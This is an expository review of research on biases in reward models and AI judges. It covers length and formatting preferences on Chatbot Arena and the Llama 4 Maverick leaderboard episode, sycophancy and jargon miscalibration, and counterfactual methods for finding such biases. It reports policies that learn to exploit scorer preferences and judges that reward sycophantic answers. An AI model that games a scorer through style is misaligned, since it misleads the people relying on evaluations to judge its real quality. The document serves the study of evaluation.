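Ravuru and Srivastava's own results on film reviews support this objection. Words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with positive reviews, but editing out patterns of this kind while keeping the sentiment the same did not significantly change the classifier's predictions for any of the 13 patterns they tested. They explain that sentiment words are how sentiment, the property being measured, appears in text. One could say the same of refusal phrases in answers to dangerous requests.

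The analysis of RewardBench 2 also involved no reward model, so it shows which patterns a scorer could exploit, not whether any scorer does. A strong pattern in the data may not affect a model. In the researchers' tests on whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, had no verified effect on either of the two classifiers they trained.

However, a response can refuse without apologizing, or apologize and then give dangerous instructions. A reward model that scores safety should rank the plain refusal above the apologetic instructions, and should give little credit for the apology itself. Comparing its scores for such responses would show whether it rewards refusal or apologetic wording.

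### Telling a useful caveat from boilerplate

A scorer that ignored all hedges would miss any that inform the reader. A hedge is informative if the model is wrong more often when it hedges. Suppose a model hedges on 20 of 100 answers. If 10 of those 20 are wrong, compared with 8 of the other 80, readers can use the hedges to decide which answers to check. If 4 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 are wrong, the error rate is 20% in both groups, and the hedges are boilerplate that doesn't help readers find errors.

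By this test, the confidence scores from the models that Leng and colleagues trained were barely better than chance, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.59. A scorer would therefore have reason to give those scores little weight, but no reason to favor high ones.

Researchers can test whether a safety warning depends on the risk by pairing a hazardous request with a harmless one in similar words, such as a question about mixing two cleaning products that react and a question about mixing two that don't. A useful warning names the reaction and appears only in response to the hazardous request. If both responses recommend consulting a professional, the reader can't use that advice to tell which mixture is dangerous.

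A caveat also has to cover the claim that is in doubt. When told to sound unsure about sloe gin, Command 52B said it didn't know much about it and offered to explain regular gin instead. It then stated, without hedging, that distillation removes the alcohol and leaves the flavors, which is wrong. A scorer that rewarded hedging phrases wherever they appeared would give this response credit for humility.

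The most direct test of a caveat would be whether readers catch more errors or make better decisions with it than without it. Asking them to rate the response is a weaker test, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study trusted assertive text more even when it contained errors.

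## Formatting preferences and leaderboard tuning

Researchers often check AI judges against public votes on Chatbot Arena, as Dubois and colleagues did when they corrected AlpacaEval for length. This assumes that voters respond mainly to an answer's content. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena, reported that length and formatting also influenced votes, enough to change the rank of several well-known models. Developers had a strong incentive to exploit this because the arena was by then the industry's most watched ranking.

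### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, because a ranking by share of votes won would favor models that happened to be paired with weak opponents. Reward model training also uses Bradley–Terry, but it scores each response, while the arena estimates one strength β for each competing model. A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through the opponents they share. The arena then rescales the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points to 51%.

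### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to this regression, one for each style feature:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z_length + γ₂z_lists + γ₃z_headers + γ₄z_bold ).

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, it is (len_A − len_B)/(len_A + len_B), which LMSYS then normalizes so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalization a 20-token gap is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The other three features use counts of list items, headers and bold passages. Length-controlled AlpacaEval is similar, but it estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas the arena's style coefficients apply to all models.

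LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the three formatting features, and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong models, an answer one normalized unit longer wins about 56% of the time, and an answer with one more normalized unit of list items wins about 51%. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the regression leaves out length, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

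The next table shows how some of the ranks changed. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
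| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length correction and eight from the formatting correction, although length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's adjustment also depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents', and a formatting correction on its own also removes some of the effect of length. On prompts the arena classifies as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

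### What the regression removes along with style

Style control has the same weakness as length-controlled AlpacaEval: it also removes credit for the useful content of longer answers. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. If voters ignored length, and longer answers won only because they included a step that the shorter ones left out, the length coefficient would still be positive. With a coefficient of 0.249, a model whose answers were always one unit longer than its opponents' would lose about 43 points that it had earned.

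The correction can also be too weak, because the effect of any feature left out of the regression stays in the model's score. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. The same limit applies, as Arena (the site's current name) acknowledges, because a positive tone may accompany a better answer. LMSYS said in 2024 it hoped to run randomized trials, which would address the problem directly by changing an answer's formatting without changing its content.

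Since March 2026 the arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the organization whose model had written the earlier turns. In May 2026 the arena added two more corrections to its text, vision, search and document rankings by including a term for each bias in the Bradley–Terry regression.

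Arena has also begun to rank models in ways that don't depend directly on votes. Its *Product Changelog* lists two rankings from July 2026, one that includes factual accuracy and an automatic one called AutoEvals. AutoEvals scores models with reward models based on millions of user preferences from the arena. If those preferences reflect a taste for length or formatting, the reward models can learn it too.

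### Format preferences in reward models

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested scorers on pairs of answers that differed only in format. Each pair had an answer containing a format, such as bold text, and the same answer with that format removed. There were 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often four preference models chose the formatted version, counting ties as half. A model that ignored the format would choose it about 50% of the time.

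| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Pairwise model (Llama-3-8B) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All four favor bold text, but they differ on emojis, so there is no single style that every scorer rewards. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX and a stronger preference for lists.

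As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs, chose the plain version in 1%, and called the other 19% ties. Bold text could also reverse its verdict between two different answers. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the shadow of a 60-meter building, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more careful notation. After the researchers bolded key terms in the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one.

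In a set of arena votes, Zhang and colleagues found that people also tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did in other data. Unlike GPT-4, the voters did not favor emojis or links. The comparison is only approximate, because these are associations and the two datasets contain different answers.

### How a few hundred pairs create a preference

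Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained more reward models on the filtered data plus a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer used bold text or lists and the rejected one was the same answer without that formatting.

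| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred (bold pairs added) | List version preferred (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500. So few pairs are enough to bias the reward model because format is the only difference within each added pair. The model can lower its loss on them only by giving the format a higher score, and none of the remaining data contradicts this. Ordinary preference data have formatted answers on both the winning and the losing side, so the same number of biased pairs might have less effect.

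In a test of best-of-n sampling, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model biased toward bold text and lists chose the one a user would see. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training amplified the formatting bias more. These experiments started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely used bold text. In offline DPO, this model wrote all the answers before training began, and the reward model labeled the best and worst of each set as a preference pair. In iterative DPO, the updated policy wrote new answers for each of three rounds. PPO also trained on the policy's current answers.

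| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | School math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

A calculation suggests why fresh answers matter. If bold text appears in 0.4% of answers, only about 2% of five-answer sets contain at least one bold answer, so the reward model can seldom select one. Once the policy uses bold text in 4.2% of answers, 19% of sets do, and the next round of training has far more examples to reinforce.

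Iterative DPO tripled the AlpacaEval win rate but raised the math score by less than four points. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for formatting, and its GPT-4 judge favors formatted answers, so some of the win-rate gain may come from formatting. The results don't show how much, because the answers may also have become more helpful in ways that a math test doesn't measure.

This can happen without anyone planting biased pairs. Zhang and colleagues also measured a policy that another group had trained from the same starting model, using iterative DPO and a reward model built on ordinary preference data. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained with the deliberately biased reward model.

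### Style in a judge's overall verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether explicit criteria keep a judge's attention on substance. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a language model judge compares each answer with a baseline. They asked the judge to assess correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall preference.

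For four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tested models' overall scores correlated almost perfectly with their style scores (0.999 on average), but less with correctness (0.88) and conciseness (0.11). These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that favors an answer overall may score it highly on every criterion, and the criteria were themselves correlated.

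The researchers therefore also altered the answers of the top-scoring model in their comparison, a small fine-tuned version of Llama 3. They told GPT-4o-mini to make the answers more repetitive, as short as possible, or sarcastic while keeping every factual claim. To create wrong answers, they changed one important fact in each by hand. The table shows how much of its benchmark score the model lost.

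| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Very concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges penalize factual errors lightly and unusual style heavily. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence, while the factual edit changes only one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also a fairly weak model and may have missed many of the errors rather than discounted them. Either way, a developer could gain more on this benchmark by adjusting tone and length than by correcting mistakes. Even outputs with no relevant content have achieved high scores on automatic benchmarks.

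### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Its launch announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, credited "an experimental chat version" with an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was different. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users had assumed the two were the same, and noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies seen on the arena.

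Meta had partly disclosed the difference. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", and Meta described the model as optimized for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions.

The arena, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena updated its policies and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd in mid-April. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a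 separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If length and markdown explained the whole difference between the two versions, the drop would probably have been larger. The rest could come from features left out of the regression, such as a warmer tone, or from better content. Emojis may not be part of the explanation, because arena voters in Zhang and colleagues' earlier data did not favor them. Ranks also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because many models on the arena have nearly equal scores.

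### Private testing before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the arena more broadly. It combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some developers tested several unreleased models at once and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 private variants on the main arena in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, and Google had 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena, and they began the study after noticing that the arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than proprietary models.

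Publishing the best of several scores is best-of-n applied to whole models, with the arena's voters as the scorer. If a developer tests N variants with estimated strengths β̂₁ to β̂_N, the published figure is their maximum, and

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k] for each variant k with the same expected score,

provided that the estimates vary. Suppose ten variants are identical and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high.

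The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

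Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the experiment shows how much chance can affect a rank but provides little evidence about the gain from real differences between versions.

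LMArena's argument holds if the best of ten identical variants got lucky, because new votes will bring its score back down. But if voters like the chosen variant more than the others, it keeps its advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if voters prefer the better model. A variant can also win because it writes longer answers, and new votes from people with the same taste will not correct that.

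The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues want the arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena instead promised that when a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but developers could still choose the variant whose style voters preferred.

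Developers also gain data from private variants, because a developer that runs its own model receives the prompts users send it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data. In an experiment, they raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena notes that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the arena itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned a style that the judge rates highly or became better at the kind of question arena users ask.

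### Deliberate tuning and ordinary training

Maverick is the best-documented case of a developer tuning a model for the arena, because both Meta and LMArena described the entry as customized. In those descriptions, neither said how Meta trained it, and we cannot tell from the number of private variants how they differed or whether Meta chose among them by arena score. The Decoder inferred from the published battles that Meta specifically aimed for long, formatted answers. This is plausible, since longer answers won more votes in LMSYS's regression.

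The evidence for other developers is more indirect. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and attributed GPT-4o-mini's surprisingly high rank to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude's refusals. Style control later supported the formatting explanation, but it has no term for refusals. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. They consider this unlikely unless developers were testing several variants at once, though these changes in first place don't show that the variants differed in style.

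A model's style is weak evidence that its developer meant to tune it for the arena. A developer who never looked at the arena could still produce a model that writes long answers full of lists, because reward models trained on ordinary preference data favor such answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO made Llama-3-8B use more bold text and lists even when the reward model's training data contained neither.

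## Counterfactual tests for bias

Much of the evidence that reward models favor long answers is correlational. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, for example, the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. But longer answers are often more complete, so a scorer that rewards only completeness would also score them higher on average.

Suppose a scorer ignores length and gives 3 points to a complete answer and 1 to an incomplete one. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are complete but only 30% of the short ones are, the long answers average 2.6 points and the short ones 1.6. The gap looks like length bias although the scorer has none, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Conversely, if the long answers in a dataset contain more mistakes, the scores from a scorer that does favor length may not correlate with length.

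A more direct test is to score a counterfactual pair, such as two versions of an answer that differ only in length. The test's reliability depends on how well the language model that rewrites the answer can change its length without changing anything else.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a feature's effect on a reward model as

effect = E[ R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) ],

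where x is the prompt, R is the score, and y₁ and y₀ are the same response with and without the feature. A dataset normally contains only one of the two, and a rewrite has to supply the other.

The difficulty is that language models change more than they are told to. GPT-4o almost always corrected spelling mistakes, even when the instruction was to change one feature and nothing else. In one test, the researchers asked whether a film review's score depends on whether it starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. One review started with "It" and was full of typing errors. The procedure went as follows:

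1. The reward model gave the original review −7.6.
2. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typing errors. The score rose to −5.6.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6.

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because both have correct spelling. RATE (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) uses only the comparison between rewrites. If the original lacks the feature, the model first adds it and then removes it. For a short answer, the estimated effect of length is therefore

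R(lengthened version) − R(lengthened version, shortened again).

RATE averages these differences over many responses. It can also average separately over responses that originally had the feature and those that lacked it, since the two averages can differ considerably.

The rewriting errors cancel if the model makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions and those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. The model corrects spelling in both directions, but it may add facts only when it lengthens an answer. If it adds a useful fact when lengthening an answer and drops it when shortening the answer, the difference in score still includes the value of that fact. Rewriting twice therefore separates length from completeness only if the model can lengthen an answer without making it more complete. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective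 standard for the quality of a rewrite and recommend reading samples and adjusting the instructions.

They tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, they added typing errors only to the film reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, both the plain comparison of averages and the single-rewrite comparison showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. The plain comparison showed a strong effect of length on the classifier's score. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate did not change.

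The choice of method also mattered for real reward models. For several models that ranked highly on RewardBench, RATE gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the plain comparison did, and larger ones for sentiment. The RATE results also suggested that OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce several biases, had reduced length bias less than it seemed to and might now penalize complexity.

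Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the plain comparison. This is probably too strong as a general claim. Policies trained with ordinary reward models write much longer answers, and correcting the rewards for length has produced better answers at matched length, which a measurement error would not explain. The average effect could also be near zero because a model rewards length on some prompts and penalizes it on others. Still, the result is good reason to distrust the size of any length bias estimated from a correlation alone.

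The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Skew and miscalibration

RATE measures how sensitive a scorer is to a feature, but not how sensitive it ought to be. Bharadwaj and colleagues combined double rewriting with human judgments to answer that question for five features:

- length, meaning wordy phrasing
- structure, meaning list formatting
- jargon, meaning technical terms the answer doesn't need
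- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

To test length, structure and jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated 100 questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. GPT-4o wrote the responses.

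The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human preference for each pair was the majority choice of three raters.

For N pairs, each with a base version and a version that has more of the feature, the two measures are

skew = (1/N) × Σ I(scorer prefers the altered version),

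miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | I(scorer prefers the altered version) − I(human majority prefers the altered version) |,

where I equals 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the scorer chooses the altered version, and it should be close to the human share. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the scorer and the majority disagree, and ideally it would be zero.

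A scorer can match the human skew and still disagree with the human majority on individual pairs. If each preferred the altered version in 60 of 100 pairs, they could disagree on as many as 80. A scorer that chose at random would have a miscalibration of 50%.

The models' average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%, so they agreed with people only somewhat more often than random choice. The reward models' miscalibration exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. Skew was 60.1% for the longer versions and 89.5% for the list versions. The reward models were nevertheless least miscalibrated on lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

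The AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, with a miscalibration of around 40%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two versions correlated with the choice between them. The correlation, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model tended to prefer the version with more of the feature, while people slightly preferred the version with less. These correlations are more informative than those from ordinary data because the two versions in a pair should have nearly the same content.

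The scoring formula probably exaggerates the disagreement because it has no value for ties, which raters could call for at least four of the features. As written, it treats any pair without a human majority for the altered version as a human preference for the base version. A scorer that picks the altered version then counts as wrong even if people saw no difference.

### The training data and a partial correction

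The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see where the reward models might have learned these preferences. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could therefore lower its training loss slightly by favoring either feature. The raters may not have chosen answers because of their lists or jargon, though, since these were ordinary answers that may differ in quality as well as style.

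The imbalance for jargon is small compared with the reward models' error on it, which suggests that the models amplify weak patterns in their data. But the correlation between jargon and human choices was also lower in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, perhaps because people notice jargon more easily when little else differs. For structure, the correlation was higher in the rewritten pairs.

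Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the preference label unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs, along with some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

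Most of the gain came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favored these two features more often than people did. In the added pairs, the feature always appears in the losing answer, so the model can learn to penalize lists even where readers want them.

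With only 100 pairs per feature, small changes could be chance. A miscalibration of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the changes for length, structure and sycophancy are each a net three to five pairs in a hundred. The average over all 500 pairs is more reliable. Testing four reward models adds less certainty than four independent tests would, because the models learned from the same preference data and judged the same pairs. GPT-4o wrote both the test responses and the rewrites for fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may be specific to its style. All the questions were single English prompts, which limits the sycophancy results in particular, because flattery may build up over a conversation.

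### Tests with a fixed list of biases

Ye and colleagues used automated edits to test judges for 12 preselected biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also covers 12 biases, including length, sycophancy and answer order, and tests both reward models and prompted judges. It compares each judge's susceptibility to these biases with its accuracy on unaltered pairs. Even accurate judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were highly susceptible to several of the biases, so high accuracy on unaltered pairs does not guarantee robustness.

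With a fixed list of biases, researchers can run the same test on many scorers, but they cannot find a bias that nobody thought to include. In 2026, several groups therefore used language models to propose candidate biases as well as to write the altered answers.

### Searching for unknown biases

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) searches for new biases by examining a judge's mistakes. It starts with seven known biases and answer pairs from RewardBench. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the rejected answer in each pair to exhibit one of the biases while trying to keep its outcome the same. The judge then chooses between the answers and explains its choice. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its faulty reasoning at greater length, which gives the teacher more material for identifying possible new biases. The teacher then merges those that overlap.

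The method tests each remaining candidate on JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs with objectively correct answers in math, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. The teacher rewrites every wrong answer to exhibit the candidate bias. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the method adds the candidate to the list. The search repeats for up to four rounds. The candidates it produced include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match the wording of a source.

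The table shows results for five of the seven judges. The last column is the average error rate across the biases that passed the test.

| Judge | Biases found | Errors on original pairs | Errors on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

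In the Qwen2.5 family, the search found fewer biases in larger models. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger judges are more stable. However, the 14-billion-parameter model's error rate rose by 10.1 points, while the smallest model's rose by only 4.5. The smallest model was already close to guessing, so its error rate could not rise much further. A weaker judge also makes more mistakes for the teacher to analyze, which may lead the search to find more biases.

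The counts are probably too high, because a candidate passes if errors increase at all. If 20 candidates had no real effect and their error rates were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, about 10 would pass. Averaging only over those that passed also overstates the typical increase.

The more serious problem is that the teacher rewrites only the wrong answer, so any general improvement it makes, such as clearer prose, gives that answer an advantage over the untouched correct one. The judge would then make more errors whichever bias the teacher had tried to add. RATE was designed to solve this problem. Lai and colleagues report that neither added length nor changed answers explain their results, but other side effects of rewriting still could. A useful control would be to have the teacher rewrite the wrong answers without adding any bias.

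The researchers also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, which strong models and people reviewed. Four of five powerful judges did no better on it than random guessing. Because the benchmark consists of answers altered to mislead judges, error rates on it don't show how often the same judges go wrong on ordinary text.

### Testing explanations in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, which produce no explanations to analyze. It describes earlier work from 2026 by Wang and others, in which language models repeatedly propose possible biases and test them. *RewardExplainer* goes further by training a language model to explain a given reward model's choices.

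The explainer receives two responses, labeled by which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes specific behaviors that might explain the difference. A rewriting model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a round of DPO, and the rest become the rejected examples, so the explainer learns to propose behaviors that affect the score.

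With a small Qwen3 model as the explainer for FsfairX, DPO training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%. GPT-4o, prompted without this training, reached 35.6%. About a quarter would pass if every rewrite moved the score up or down at random, so the trained explainer is clearly informative, though more than half of its explanations still failed.

Testing both the addition and the removal of a behavior gives some protection against rewriting errors. If the rewriting model improves whatever it touches, both changes will raise the score, and the explanation that the behavior itself raises the score fails. But the test does not distinguish a bias from a good reason for a higher score. Adding a missing step to a proof should raise its score, and removing one should lower it. He and colleagues therefore filter out behaviors that seem related to real quality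 before they use the rest to build corrective training data. This filter depends on a judgment about what counts as quality.

### Starting from disagreements with people

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, presents HUB-J, a method that identifies candidate biases from cases where an AI judge and human raters disagree. HUB-J then alters the answers in cases where they agree and measures how often the judge changes its decision. It uses a regression to estimate the effect of each bias and remove it from the judge's verdicts without retraining.

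EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a study that used 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement from five public preference datasets. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed for each of five features.

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
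| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's summary gives 28.6% as the average of all five figures, but they average 16%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when the answers became comprehensive lists, and 36.6% in separate tests that changed the answers' length. The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

The two lowest figures may be mostly noise. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a reversal rate of 8% means little unless we know how often this happens.

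The highest figure is also hard to interpret because a "comprehensive" list may cover more than the answer it replaces, so the judge could be responding to completeness. People might have changed their minds too, since the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred list versions. The disagreements between people and the judge concern the original answers, so new human judgments of the rewritten ones would be needed to show whether the judge was wrong to change its verdict.

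Starting from disagreements between people and the judge also misses any bias they share, such as a preference for confident wrong answers. BiasScope could detect this preference, but only on questions that have correct answers, because it relies on those answers.

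## Whether biases come from raters or from reward learning

Counterfactual tests can show that a scorer favors a feature, but not why. In 2023 researchers mostly blamed the raters. If raters choose long, confident or agreeable answers, a reward model fitted to their choices will score such answers highly. Later results pointed to two other sources. Training can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference, and a reward model can keep preferences from the pretrained model it started as. The source matters because more careful raters would do little about a bias that comes from the pretrained model.

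### Raters who prefer the feature

Checking an answer takes time and knowledge, and many raters have little of either. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text, and arena voters tended to choose formatted answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar cause of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data on 23 features, such as truthfulness. They then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from these features.

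Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped. In a separate test, people usually preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake to a well-written one that confirmed it, though not reliably.

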